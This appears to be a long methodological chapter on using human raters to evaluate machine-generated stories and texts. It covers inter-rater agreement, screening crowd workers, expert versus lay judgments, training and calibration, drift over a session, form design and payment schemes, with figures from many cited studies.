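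Each rater received 13 stories, one from every source, so a strict rater lowered the scores of all the sources alike. The researchers decided against a separate calibration exercise, partly to save the volunteers time. The raters already knew the marking scheme, had all 13 stories from the start, and could go back and change a score. This gave them a standard of comparison that workers who saw only GPT-2's stories had lacked.

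Agreement was moderate, with a weighted kappa of 0.48. Kappa, like alpha, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and the weighted version penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. The wide spread in quality may help explain why this is far higher than the English teachers' figures. The sources' average scores ranged from 32.1 to 80.2, and raters easily agree that a very bad story is worse than a good one. *RAVEL* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.71 among 36 hired raters, most with a background in the humanities or social sciences, who also scored sets of texts written to the same instruction.

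Expertise doesn't keep agreement high when the texts are difficult. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), subject experts assigned texts to categories, which is usually easier than judging quality. They agreed with one another 93% of the time on ordinary texts but only 60% on texts that language models had disagreed on. Non-experts' agreement fell similarly.

### Screening the crowd

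When Chhun and colleagues collected the HANNA ratings, they followed the advice to put the human story beside the one under review. They admitted only workers in five English-speaking countries who held Amazon's "Masters" status, and paid them $0.28 per story. They rejected any rating made in under 30 seconds and asked workers to name the first character to check that they had read the story.

In one case, three workers produced more than 78% of the ratings. Even on a marketplace with many thousands of workers, a study can depend on the tastes of three people unless the researchers limit how many items each person may rate. But a limit also removes the workers who have had enough practice to use the scale consistently.

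A more thorough approach is to test workers before hiring them. Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2023) did this for summary raters in *A Needle in a Haystack*. They gave 200 experienced workers written training, then asked yes-or-no questions about three summaries and included a hidden instruction to check attention. Sixty-two workers missed the hidden instruction, and only 26 made at most one mistake on the other questions. Those 26 could go on to about an hour of further rating, and 12 finished it. The process cost $514, or about $43 for each of the 12.

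The eight who then completed the main task reached an alpha of 0.53, compared with 0.08 for 276 workers who had not taken the test. Filtering the untested workers afterwards by reading time and number of tasks left their alpha almost unchanged. A minimum reading time can remove bad data, as it did for Karpinska and colleagues, but the remaining raters may still disagree. The test did not guarantee careful work either, as one of the 12 submitted most of the later tasks faster than a person could read them.

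High agreement also didn't show that the selected workers were right. On a sample of 50 questions, their scores had a correlation of 0.03 with expert judgments, but the interval, from −0.61 to 0.65, is too wide to support any conclusion. The method is riskier for stories, because a test question about whether a summary contradicts its source has a correct answer, while one about whether a story is moving does not. A researcher who keeps only the workers who share their opinion will get high agreement because they selected for it.

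### Where writers and general readers disagree

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) is the largest recent comparison of expert and lay readers judging the same texts. The researchers recruited 28 writers from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes and 516 college-educated readers from Prolific, a site for research participants. The writers and three AI models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) each imitated well-known authors in passages of up to 450 words. Both groups then compared a human and an AI passage with the same content, without knowing which was which. They chose the better written passage and, in a separate task, the one closer to the imitated author's style.

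At first the models worked only from instructions and 20 sample passages. For 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on each author's complete works.

Chakrabarty and colleagues report their results as odds ratios, which make the preferences look stronger than they were. Each ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one. Because readers had to choose one of the two, the ratio is the square of the ordinary odds of choosing the AI passage. The MFA readers' odds ratio of 0.13 for quality therefore means that they chose the AI passage about 27% of the time, not the 12% that ordinary odds of 0.13 would imply. The table converts the other ratios for prompted models in the same way and uses the published probabilities for the fine-tuned ones.

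| Readers and question | AI chosen, prompted | Kappa | AI chosen, fine-tuned | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFA readers, quality | 27% | 0.41 | 58% | 0.67 |
| MFA readers, style | 29% | 0.58 | 74% | 0.54 |
| General readers, quality | 57% | 0.08 | 70% | 0.12 |
| General readers, style | 51% | 0.10 | 80% | 0.26 |

The two groups reached opposite verdicts on the quality of prompted AI writing. Both preferred the writing of fine-tuned AI, general readers by a wider margin. In a March 2026 *New York Times* quiz that Chakrabarty and colleagues cite, 54% of more than 86,000 readers also preferred the AI passages.

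The general readers barely agreed with one another, so they may not have been paying attention. Skimming might explain why they preferred AI writing, because a hurried reader may favour whatever is easiest to take in. Pure guessing can't explain it, since it would pull their choices towards 50% but not past it. The researchers required written reasons and removed people who spent under 30 seconds on a pair, but reading two 450-word passages takes four and a half minutes at 200 words a minute. More careful reading might have narrowed the gap between the groups.

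The raters' reasons suggest that the two groups were also looking for different things. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) analysed the explanations of the same 28 experts and 131 lay readers. Lay readers mostly mentioned flow, organisation and clarity, and often chose a passage because it was "easier to follow". Experts wrote about narrative voice, the characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax. These models' passages tended to be clear but full of clichés, so each group could have been applying its own standard correctly.

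The MFA readers were not neutral judges either. They had written the human passages, so although nobody judged their own work, they were comparing their peers' writing with a machine's. They may also have recognised the machine's style, since they chose a prompted passage less often the more strongly an AI detector flagged it. General readers' choices varied much less with the detector's result. Hiding the label doesn't keep a comparison blind if raters can identify the author from the style. According to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026), a study by Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg found that people preferred AI-generated writing particularly when they mistakenly believed that a person had written it.

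Earlier studies had suggested the same thing, but less clearly. *The Reader is the Metric* lists six comparisons of human and AI writing. AI did better in both comparisons judged by ordinary readers and worse in both judged by literary experts. However, the experts compared AI with professional writers, while one of the lay groups compared it with average ones. The paper also modelled the preferences of 101 raters and found two broad types. The first, mostly lay readers, responded to readability and rich language. The second, mostly expert readers, gave more weight to themes, rhetorical variety and changes of emotional tone. But each of the paper's five datasets used only one kind of rater, so differences between readers are hard to separate from differences between the texts. Chakrabarty and colleagues avoided this problem by giving experts and lay readers the same pairs of texts.

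What raters notice may depend on their task as well as their training. In *Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?* (Farrell, 2026), eighteen visitors to a public library gave two ChatGPT-4o stories 7.33 and 7.42 out of 10, and one by the novelist Alberto Moravia 6.83, a difference too small to mean much with so few people. None of them mentioned the grammatical errors and English turns of phrase that translators and translation students had noticed in the same stories. Those groups had been looking for signs of AI, so either their training or their instructions could explain the difference.

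### Matching the raters to the claim

Price differs less between groups than their titles suggest, until a study needs professional writers.

| Raters | What each judgment covered | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk workers | One story of up to 150 words, four scores | $0.24 |
| English teachers | The same | $0.31 to $0.44 |
| UCLA students in 2024 | One story of about 450 words, five scores | $1.03 |
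| MFA-trained readers | Two passages of up to 450 words, one choice with reasons | $7.50 |

Per word read, the students cost only about 40% more than the crowd workers, while the MFA readers cost at least five times as much. For most studies, then, the claim researchers want to make is a better reason than cost to choose one group over another.

To support a claim that the public prefers one system's stories, researchers should recruit many raters from that public. Low agreement among these raters is part of the finding, since it means that a story that pleases one reader may not please another. Three professional writers can't represent the public, even if they agree closely. Seven English and psychology students can't either, and their votes on GPT-5 show what a few keen young readers thought of it.

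To test a claim about craft, such as that a model writes well enough for a literary magazine, the raters should be people who edit, teach or practise that kind of writing. They should not have written the competing texts, and it helps to ask them afterwards which texts they took for AI. Their expertise must also fit the criterion. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), three communication specialists judged supportive conversations, which a novelist would not be specially qualified to do. Even the specialists sometimes disagreed, and the paper warns against treating their ratings as the truth.

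Some criteria depend much less on taste. Most careful readers can check whether a story follows its prompt or contradicts itself, and when the English teachers rated GPT-2, they agreed most on relevance. Screened crowd workers are a reasonable choice for these criteria if the researchers include some items with known answers, measure real working times and limit each person's share of the ratings.

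Researchers who want to make claims about both craft and popularity need two panels and should report each panel's results separately. Chakrabarty and colleagues do this for their main results, but they pool the panels when they break the results down by author. They report that readers preferred the fine-tuned model's writing for 28 of the 30 authors. Each pair had 21 general readers and three MFA readers, so seven eighths of the votes came from the group that liked AI writing more.

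## Training and calibrating raters

Researchers train raters by explaining the criteria, giving them practice and, usually, calibrating them. In terms of the first section's sum, good training reduces differences in severity and the errors that come from misunderstanding the task. It may also reduce differences in taste, but whether that is an improvement depends on the criterion.

Each of the story-rating studies described so far trained all its raters or none, so these studies can't show the effect of training. Better evidence comes from language testing, where researchers have compared raters' scores before and after training.

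### From the first explanation to independent rating

Suppose a team wants four raters to score 200 stories for coherence. The team first explains the criterion so that all four answer the same question. A few extreme cases are enough to check that they do. If a gripping story brings a dead character back without explanation and a rater gives it 5 for coherence, that rater is probably scoring enjoyment. A poor explanation can also add errors, as the UCLA warm-up tutorial did when it confused the characters' emotions with the reader's.

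Next, the raters study anchors, which are descriptions or sample texts that show what a point on the scale means. Anchors should mainly reduce differences in severity, because a rater who has seen a sample story scored 3 no longer has to decide alone how many unresolved plot points make a story average. If the anchors work, the raters' average scores for the same new stories will move closer together.

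Raters may score fairly well with only anchors (example responses) to guide them. Davis (2014) had 20 experienced English teachers score recorded answers from the TOEFL speaking test, an exam for learners of English. In the first session, the teachers had example responses but no training or scoring guide. Their severity and consistency already met the usual standard for working language tests. Training then raised their agreement with one another and with established reference scores. Novices might have needed more than examples to start so well.

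The raters then practise on stories the team has kept out of the main study, since otherwise they would remember the scores they had discussed. They work alone and write a short reason for each score. The English teachers needed 10 to 20 stories to get used to the scale, so three or four practice stories are probably too few.

The team can work out what to fix from the pattern of disagreement in the practice scores. If Ben scores every story a point below Ana, he is stricter, and more anchors may help. If they rank the stories differently, they may understand coherence differently or simply prefer different stories, and their written reasons may show which. A single odd score is more likely to be a slip.

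Discussing the disagreements should clear up misunderstandings and reveal rules missing from the instructions, as the English teachers' meeting did. But agreement at the end of a meeting is weak evidence that the discussion worked, because a rater may give way to a confident colleague. The discussion has worked if the raters also agree on stories they haven't discussed.

Discussion may add little when the scoring guide is already mature. Raczynski (2014) randomly assigned 66 raters for a statewide writing test to train either at their own pace or together. Both groups received frame-of-reference training, which teaches a shared standard through examples. They then scored the same 50 essays and were equally accurate, judged against expert scores. A large testing programme has probably settled most of the hard questions beforehand, but a team with a new criterion still has to find them.

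After the discussion, the team adds its decisions to the written guide, or each rater will remember a different version. The team can test the revised guide by giving it to someone who missed the discussion and comparing their scores with the group's.

In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021), Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues followed several of these steps with nine full-time raters, who judged whether a source document supported a model's statements. In a pilot of 50 to 100 items, the raters justified every judgment in writing. The researchers used these justifications to find common errors, explained the errors to the raters and changed the instructions. Later they ruled on difficult cases the raters had collected, and added recurring ones to the guide.

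Raters can be too forgiving of unclear text when they can look up its meaning in the source. To address this, one study changed its rating form to hide the source until the rater had decided whether the text made sense without it.

The team then tests the raters again on new stories. Five stories are too few, because a correlation of 0.6 between two raters' scores would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.6 to 0.97. With 50 stories, the interval would run from 0.39 to 0.75.

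The raters score the 200 stories only after training, and they work without consulting one another. If they kept conferring, their agreement would not show that they had reached the same judgment separately. The team can mix in a few practice stories to detect drift, a change in a rater's standards during the work.

### Three short trainings for crowd workers

Crowdsourced studies usually skip most of these steps. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) tested whether a short training at the start of the task would help. They showed each Mechanical Turk worker five stories, news articles or recipes of just over 100 words and asked whether a person or GPT-3, a model now long obsolete, had written each one. Without training, 390 workers were right 49.9% of the time, no better than guessing. Workers who judged texts by the older GPT-2 were right 57.9% of the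 time.

The researchers then recruited 1,170 new workers for the GPT-3 task and gave each one of three kinds of training. Some read instructions that told them to look for repetition and factual errors, and warned them that grammar, spelling and style could mislead. Others practised on three example texts and saw the answer and an explanation after each guess. The rest saw the same three texts, each paired with a text from the other source, and guessed which one the machine wrote.

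| Training | Pay | Accuracy | Alpha across the three kinds of text | "Definitely" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.25 | 0.50 | 0.00 to 0.05 | 50% |
| Instructions | $1.25 | 0.52 | 0.05 to 0.11 | 49% |
| Examples | $1.75 | 0.55 | 0.05 to 0.06 | 65% |
| Comparison | $2.25 | 0.53 | 0.06 to 0.08 | 53% |

Only the examples produced a statistically significant gain in overall accuracy, and that gain was not significant for stories, news or recipes taken separately. The workers' confidence rose much more than their accuracy. Agreement stayed close to chance and was highest, at 0.11, for stories after the written instructions, where workers were still right only half the time.

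The examples did change what workers paid attention to. Clark and colleagues sorted the reasons given in 150 explanations from untrained workers and 150 from workers who had practised on examples. The share of reasons about content rose from 24.6% to 50.0%, while the share about form, such as spelling and style, fell from 47.1% to 32.5%. Partly for this reason, they still recommend training crowd workers with examples.

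Telling whether a person or a machine wrote a text is a different task from judging its quality, so these figures can't show how much training would improve quality ratings. Researchers can measure whether training made workers more accurate at detection because authorship has a correct answer. A rater who learns that repetition is a sign of machine writing still hasn't learned how much repetition harms a story. People also write bad stories, and a rater who is good at detection would label a clumsy Reddit post "human" without judging its quality.

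The low agreement here is also weaker evidence that raters were inattentive. If a model's texts look just like human ones, even attentive raters can't tell who wrote them and will disagree, though they might still agree about which texts are better. In a later study, *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?*, Dou, Forbes and colleagues had crowd workers mark the errors in a text instead of guessing its author.

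### What training changes in essay marking

Readers can grade the same essay very differently when nobody tries to make them agree. Diederich, French and Carlton (1961), in *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, collected grades from 53 readers for 300 papers by college freshmen. The readers included English teachers, scientists, editors, lawyers and business executives. On a nine-point scale, 94% of the papers received at least seven different grades. The median correlation between two readers was 0.31, which is low for papers that varied so widely in quality. This correlation is more informative than the spread of grades, because with 53 readers a few eccentric grades are enough to produce that spread.

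Diederich and colleagues found that more than half of the variability in grades came from random error or the preferences of individual readers. They also looked for groups of readers with similar standards and found five "schools of thought". *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers* (Torgerson and Green, 1950), an earlier study of 20 readers, found considerable general agreement and three weak groups that may have arisen by chance.

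Cushing Weigle (1998), in *Using FACETS to model rater training effects*, estimated how training affected each rater's severity and consistency. Eight experienced and eight inexperienced raters scored overlapping sets of essays from UCLA's placement exam in English as a second language, before and after training. A consistent rater's scores are close to what the rater's severity and the quality of the essays would predict.

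Before training, the inexperienced raters were stricter and less consistent than the experienced ones. After training, the two groups were more alike and most raters were more consistent, but significant differences in severity remained. Cushing Weigle concludes that training is better at making a rater's scores predictable than at making different raters give the same score. Some of the gain in consistency may have come from practice in scoring essays, since a before-and-after comparison can't separate that from the effect of training.

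Eckes cites three other studies that also found that training did not remove differences in severity, including Lumley and McNamara's (1995) work on a speaking test and Cushing Weigle's study. Researchers can estimate a consistent rater's severity and correct for it statistically, but they can't do the same for a rater who is strict on some texts and lenient on others for no clear reason. It is therefore more important for training to make raters consistent than equally strict.

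How long the benefit lasts is less certain. Eckes also cites a study by Fitzpatrick and colleagues (1998), in which differences in severity persisted in groups of raters for three years. That is evidence that severity is stable, but it doesn't show whether trained raters stay consistent. *The influence of training and experience on rater performance* (2016), a later account of the TOEFL experiment, reports that the teachers scored 100 responses in each of three sessions after training, and that this experience changed their scoring little. The improvement therefore seems to have lasted for at least three sessions. A study that runs for months should retest its raters along the way.

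### Two training procedures from 2026

Two evaluations from 2026 describe their calibration in detail and report how well the raters agreed afterwards. Neither involved stories.

In *EduIllustrate* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), twenty graduate students scored illustrated explanations that models had written for school maths and science problems. They rated each explanation on seven criteria, scoring each criterion 0, 0.5 or 1. In training, the students saw one good and one poor example for each criterion and discussed borderline cases together. They then scored five held-out explanations, and those who agreed too little with the group received more feedback. Alpha in this pilot was above 0.60, which the researchers took as confirmation that the raters were ready.

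In the main round, the students scored 30 explanations. Alpha was 0.84 for logical coherence and 0.80 for how well the diagrams matched the problem. But it was only 0.30 for visual consistency and 0.32 for diagram layout, although the training had particularly emphasized these two criteria.

The pilot did not reveal this, for one of two likely reasons. If the pilot figure combined all seven criteria, the raters could have passed with the same two weak ones, since the seven alphas from the main round average 0.61. If each criterion passed separately, five explanations were too few to give a dependable result. A pilot should report alpha for each criterion and use more items. Bi and colleagues conclude that the two weak criteria need better definitions. That would probably help more than extra training, since practice can't help much if raters don't know what they should be judging.

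Sayyad, Emmons and colleagues (2026) used a moderated meeting to calibrate the raters in *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents*. Three raters first independently scored the same five recordings of customer-service calls with an AI voice agent, from 1 to 5 on eight criteria. They then met with a moderator, discussed their disagreements criterion by criterion and agreed on how to interpret the scoring guide. The team did not change the written anchors and kept only informal notes of the raters' decisions. The raters then scored 209 recordings.

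Alpha in this main round ranged from −0.15 to 0.08. Raters still differed greatly in severity. For audio clarity, one rater averaged 3.66 and another 4.78.

Sayyad and colleagues attribute the low alphas to scores that cluster near 5, because alpha can be close to zero when scores barely vary. They add that the raters agreed on the vast majority of recordings in absolute terms, citing 90.9% for speech clarity. But that figure is the share of recordings on which an AI judge came within one point of the raters' average. The three raters were all within a point of one another on only 50.7% of recordings. For the audio quality of interruptions, they were that close on only 17.7%, and clustering near 5 can't explain that, because the average score was 3.20.

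The raters still disagreed after the meeting. They might have disagreed more without it, but the team did not retest them between the meeting and the main round, so nobody can tell whether it helped.

### Whether training teaches the researchers' taste

Suppose the researchers like spare prose and choose a spare story as the anchor for a 5 in engagement. Conscientious raters will learn to give ornate stories lower scores. Alpha will rise, and so will the scores of any model that writes like the anchor. The researchers will then be reporting their own taste as the panel's judgment.

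Studies of essay marking give this objection some support. Lumley found that raters try to follow the scale but are heavily influenced by their first, intuitive impression of a text, and concluded that raters need constraints such as training to score reliably. Raters can set that impression aside without much loss when they score grammar, but not when they score engagement, because the impression is what the study is trying to measure. If Diederich's schools of thought are real, a panel with high agreement may have adopted the standards of one school.

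Cushing Weigle's results can't show whether raters made fewer mistakes or gave up unusual tastes that they had applied carefully. Either change would make their scores more predictable, and a consistency measure that compares each rater with the others can't distinguish between the two.

Some influences on untrained raters have little to do with the text, which is the best reply to the objection. In *The effect of training and rater differences on oral proficiency assessment*, 82 untrained raters judged recordings of people speaking English as a second language. About 20% of the variation in their scores was related to the raters' backgrounds and attitudes, most strongly to whether they were native speakers. A short online training greatly reduced this influence. However, the researchers tested the training on a subsample of especially strict and especially lenient raters, and raters who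 give extreme scores tend to move towards the average when they score again, even without training.

In story rating, though, differences between groups of readers may be part of the result, and training that removed them would hide that information.

Researchers can also check whether trained raters still judge as the intended audience would. Lumley's *The judgements of language-trained raters and doctors in a test of English* reports such a check for an exam taken by health professionals who trained abroad. Ten trained language raters and ten doctors judged the same 20 recordings, and their judgments were broadly similar. The exam's criteria may still miss what matters to people who work in the field. O'Hagan, Pill and Zhang describe two further criteria for the same speaking test, designed to reflect what experts in the profession value.

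The objection is therefore weak for coherence, provided that the researchers publish their definition and claim only that the stories meet it. Raters should learn to apply that definition even if they prefer another. The objection is much stronger for engagement and empathy, where training should explain the question and the scale and use several kinds of story as anchors for each point, but should not correct a rater's reactions.

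A team could test whether training teaches raters the researchers' taste by training a random half of the raters and comparing how the two halves rank the systems. If the trained raters agree more with each other but produce much the same ranking as the untrained raters, training has mostly removed noise. If the trained raters rank systems that write like the anchor examples higher than the untrained raters do, they have probably learned the researchers' taste.

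## Session length, order and pay

Calibration gives raters a shared standard at the start of a study, but they still have to keep to it. Scoring 100 stories can take a rater eight hours or more, during which even a careful rater may tire, hurry or become stricter. Researchers try to prevent this by how they divide, order and pay for the work, but they have tested few of the usual arrangements.

### How scores change as raters work

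A tired rater may start to skim. This increases momentary error in the first section's sum, because the score then depends on which paragraphs the rater happened to read. Some raters stop judging each story and give a 4 to one after another. Others read as carefully as before, but their standards drift, so a story may get a lower score in the last hour than it would have in the first.

The texts a rater has just read can also affect the next scores. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), one rater noticed this during a second round of rating texts for subjectivity. After several highly subjective texts in a row, the rater tended to score the next ones lower than they might have after more objective texts.

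Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, used existing data to measure how the previous item affects a rating. In one dataset, at least 15 workers scored each translated sentence for how well it kept the meaning of a reference translation. A translation scored 0.18 standard deviations higher after a good translation than after a bad one. For a rater whose story scores have a standard deviation of one point, that is almost a fifth of a point.

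The effect was much stronger among workers who had failed the quality checks. Among the others, it shrank over the 100 items in each set. Fatigue should have made it grow, so these workers were probably still settling on how to use the scale. In two tasks with only two possible answers, workers who didn't give one answer throughout were less likely than expected to repeat their previous answer. Because the direction of the effect varies between tasks, researchers can't remove it with a standard correction.

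### Falling agreement over seven batches

In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) followed three students, all native speakers of Setswana, for about ten weeks. The students labelled seven batches of 500 tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. The results may not carry over to scores for story quality, because the students were labelling sentiment. But the software recorded the time of every label, and few studies have that data.

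Agreement fell from a kappa of 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. This version of kappa treats all five labels as equally likely by chance, so two students chose the same label for about 94% of tweets in the first batch and 68% in the seventh. Reporting only the kappa for the whole dataset, 0.76, which by convention counts as excellent, would have hidden this decline.

Runs of identical labels grew longer over the same period. At first the students gave the same label to an average of 1.4 or 1.5 tweets in a row, and by the last two batches the average was 1.7 to 1.9. Abdulmumin and colleagues take this as a sign that two of the students had begun to label without thinking, but a small change in the mix of tweets could account for part of the rise. Neutral and negative tweets each made up over 40% of the final dataset, so even a careful rater who read them in random order would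 average runs of about 1.6. A better test is to shuffle a rater's labels many times and see how often the shuffled labels contain runs as long as the real ones.

The students' speed didn't explain their disagreement. Their median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in training to under nine in the sixth batch, but they spent as long on the tweets they disagreed about as on the others. Agreement also fell most sharply after their speed had levelled off.

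The best predictor of agreement was the time between the first and last student's label for the same tweet. Kappa was 0.98 for the 901 tweets that all three students labelled within a minute of each other, and 0.65 for the 2,148 where the gap was more than a day. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who label at the same time have similar energy and read borderline cases in similar ways. They recommend that all raters finish a batch within 48 hours, or label together online.

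Agreement may also have declined partly because the students began to judge alone. Three students labelled the same tweet within the same minute 901 times, so they were probably going through the list together. They couldn't see one another's labels, but they may have talked. If they did, the early agreement was too high, and joint sessions would raise kappa without improving the labels. The later batches also coincided with tests and deadlines at the university, so the study can't separate fatigue with the labelling from pressure of other work.

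### Repeating early items to measure drift

When agreement between raters falls, it isn't clear which rater has changed. A more direct test is to repeat some early items later, without telling the raters, and compare each rater's two sets of answers.

*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) studies a habit of machine-influenced prose, the use of "rather than". Two of the researchers, A1 and A2, judged whether each of 1,000 uses in research papers was annoying or legitimate. In each of two batches, 40 early items were shown again later under new identifiers. A1 gave the same label both times to 61 of the 80 repeated items, and A2 to 67.

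A1 changed three labels to "annoying" and four away from it, while A2 changed two to "annoying" and none away from it. Together, these changes roughly cancel out, which suggests momentary error rather than drift, because drift would push most of them in the same direction.

However, the largest change could not have been detected from the repeats, because each item was repeated only within its own batch. A2 found 5.6% of the uses from 2026 papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, with little change within either batch. Chance may explain some of the rise. A study that lasts several days should repeat some items from the first day on the last.

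For story scores, researchers can subtract the first score from the second for each repeated story. The average difference estimates drift, and the spread of the differences reflects momentary error. Suppose a rater scores 40 stories twice, the second scores average 0.3 points lower, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.9. The 95% interval for the drift is −0.59 to −0.01, so the rater has probably become stricter. With only ten repeats, the same figures would give an interval of −0.94 to 0.34, which is too wide to be useful.

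At the UCLA students' pace, repeating forty stories would add more than three hours of work. People also remember stories better than single sentences, and a rater who recognises a story may repeat the old score from memory, which would hide drift. If every rater reads in a different random order, drift can be checked without repeats by comparing the scores for stories read early with the scores for stories read late. This works for the panel as a whole but is less precise for a single rater, whose early stories may have been better than the later ones.

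Asking raters whether they are tired is much easier, but their answers are weak evidence about their scores, as with the UCLA students' exit survey. Zamaraeva and colleagues could check one rater's report against the labels. A1 reported getting tired and getting better at spotting annoying uses, yet A1's rate of annoying uses in 2026 papers was almost the same in both batches (11.5% and 11.6%). There were some signs that A1 had become more sensitive. All four of the uses from 2019 papers that annoyed A1 came in the second batch, and the rate for 2026 papers rose to 17.9% in a later set. A1's report was partly right, but it would have been a poor way to decide which labels to distrust.

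### Batches, breaks and order

Researchers often set batch size by counting items, but the same count can mean very different amounts of work. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* gave each crowd worker only 20 texts to reduce fatigue. The UCLA students also had batches of 20, but at their pace one batch took more than an hour and a half. Reading and scoring time is a better basis for batch size. If a story takes five minutes to read and score, a batch of eight takes 40 minutes. Choosing 40 minutes would still be a guess, since none of these studies compared batches of different lengths.

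Teams also set breaks by custom. A required break affects the raters who most want to finish quickly, while an optional one may mainly help those who would have rested anyway. A team with enough raters could test both batch lengths and breaks by assigning them at random and comparing how much ratings of repeated items drift.

Better evidence supports giving each rater a separate random order. In the translation data, every worker saw a set in the same order, so adding workers did little to reduce the previous item's influence. The difference was 0.18 standard deviations for one worker's scores and 0.12 for the average of 15, because all 15 had just read the same good or bad translation. With separate orders, a story follows a strong one for some raters and a weak one for others, so the effects tend to cancel. Mathur and colleagues recommend separate orders on statistical grounds but did not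 test them in an experiment.

A shared order can also make raters seem to agree more than they do, because they tend to make the same errors on the same items. When each rater has a different order, those errors fall on different items and show up as disagreement. This may explain some of the disagreement among the Estonian raters, who each had their own order.

Mixing all the systems in every batch keeps changes in a rater's strictness from biasing the comparison between them. Suppose a rater becomes 0.3 points stricter between the first batch and the last. If model A's stories fill the first batch and model B's fill the last, B's average will be 0.3 points lower than A's even if its stories are just as good. If each batch of eight contains two stories from each of four systems, all four averages fall by the same amount. The three English teachers who rated GPT-2 had read all the human stories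 a week earlier, so any change in their strictness during that week became part of the measured difference in quality. None of these studies tested mixing, so the case for it rests on this arithmetic.

### The rating screen

A badly designed form adds work unrelated to judging. In *Designing Usable Interfaces for Human Evaluation of LLM-Generated Texts* (2025), Mertsiotaki, Hofmann and colleagues watched five people score eight short texts on ten criteria. The raters had to keep scrolling up to reread the text. To see a criterion's definition, they had to hold the mouse over a small icon, and clicking the icon sent them to the top of the page.

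The researchers then kept the text in view, let raters click to expand the definitions, put all the questions in one grid and labelled every point on the scale in words. Five new raters gave the middle score 33 times out of about 400 scores, compared with 59 times out of about 400 in the first group. The new raters also took about 16 minutes longer, mostly because they wrote more comments.

Mertsiotaki and colleagues suggest that the new form made people think more carefully. But each version had only five raters, so one or two who favored the middle score could have produced much of the difference. The new labels may also have changed how people used the scale. Reliability rose only from 0.965 to 0.975. The paper gives both figures a confidence interval of −0.18 to 0.26, which contains neither, so there must be a mistake.

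Keeping the text and definitions in view is still sensible, because it takes little effort and the raters had asked for something like it. Two of the five people who used the new form had trouble finding the definitions, so a team should watch someone try its form before the study begins.

Layout can change the answers even to simple questions. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) describes work by Beck and colleagues in which raters looked for hate speech and offensive language in tweets. With both questions on one screen, raters found hate speech in 41.3% of tweets and offensive language in 40.0%. In another version, which asked the questions in a particular order, the figures were 39.3% and 33.8%. A team that changes its form halfway through a study may therefore mistake the effect of the change for drift.

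### Four ways to pay

Suppose crowd workers earn $0.20 for each 150-word story. Reading one takes 45 seconds at 200 words a minute, so a quick but honest rater might need 50 seconds to read and score it. That rater can score 72 stories an hour and earn $14.40. A rater who spends 13 seconds per story, as one worker in the Mechanical Turk experiments did, can earn about $55 an hour, almost four times as much, unless the researchers notice the skimming.

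| Payment | What happens if a rater works twice as fast | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Fee per item | Hourly earnings double, and the rater can take on more items | Rewards skimming |
| Flat fee for a fixed set | Hourly earnings double, but total pay stays the same | Rewards finishing early |
| Hourly wage | Total pay for the set halves | Needs a reliable record of working time |
| Bonus for accuracy | The rater may lose the bonus | Needs a measure of accuracy |

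The UCLA students received a flat fee of $100, so a student who rushed could have finished sooner for the same money but couldn't have earned more by rating extra stories. An hourly wage removes the incentive to rush, but some raters may then work slowly or leave the page open without working.

One compromise is to set the fee from a target hourly wage. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) aimed for $12 an hour and raised the payment if the task took longer than estimated. This protects slower readers, although a rater who skims still earns more per hour.

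In experiments on Mechanical Turk, Mason and Watts (2009) found that higher pay led people to do more tasks but not to do them better. People who were paid more also thought their work was worth more, so the extra money may not have motivated them to try harder. The method of payment mattered more than the amount. In a word puzzle, people did better work for less money when they were paid for meeting a quota than when they were paid for each word.

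Ho and colleagues tested bonuses for good work on the same site in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015). Large enough bonuses improved quality across a wide range of required standards. Earlier experiments had produced mixed results, possibly because workers, who often fear having their work rejected, behave as if their ordinary pay already depended on quality.

Bonuses for good ratings are hard to set when there is no right answer. If researchers pay for agreement with other raters, someone who thinks a story deserves a 5 but expects most people to give it a 4 will earn more by answering 4. Alpha would rise as honest differences in taste disappeared from the ratings. A bonus for matching an expert rewards raters for adopting the expert's taste. A rater can earn a bonus for consistency on repeated stories by giving every story a 3.

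It is safer to reward evidence of careful reading, such as a correct answer about how the story ends. In the translation study, researchers also checked the scores themselves. Each set of 100 items included ten translations that they had deliberately damaged, along with the originals, and ten exact repeats. A good worker should score the damaged versions lower than the originals, and that gap should be larger than the difference between the worker's scores for repeated items. A team could test coherence ratings the same way by rearranging the paragraphs of a few stories. The method is less suitable for empathy, because nobody can be sure which changes should lower it.

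Another option is to take test questions from items on which earlier raters agreed very closely. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* used four such questions. In story rating, these will often be the easiest items, so a rater might answer them correctly while skimming the rest.

Careless work costs money even when researchers catch it. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of whether "they" refers to one person or several, the researchers discarded the answers of 23 of 41 crowd workers but had to pay them all. This raised the cost of 100 usable answers from $40.98 to $93.33. Local students' answers cost $68.75 per 100 and were more accurate than those of the crowd workers who described themselves as experts in English.

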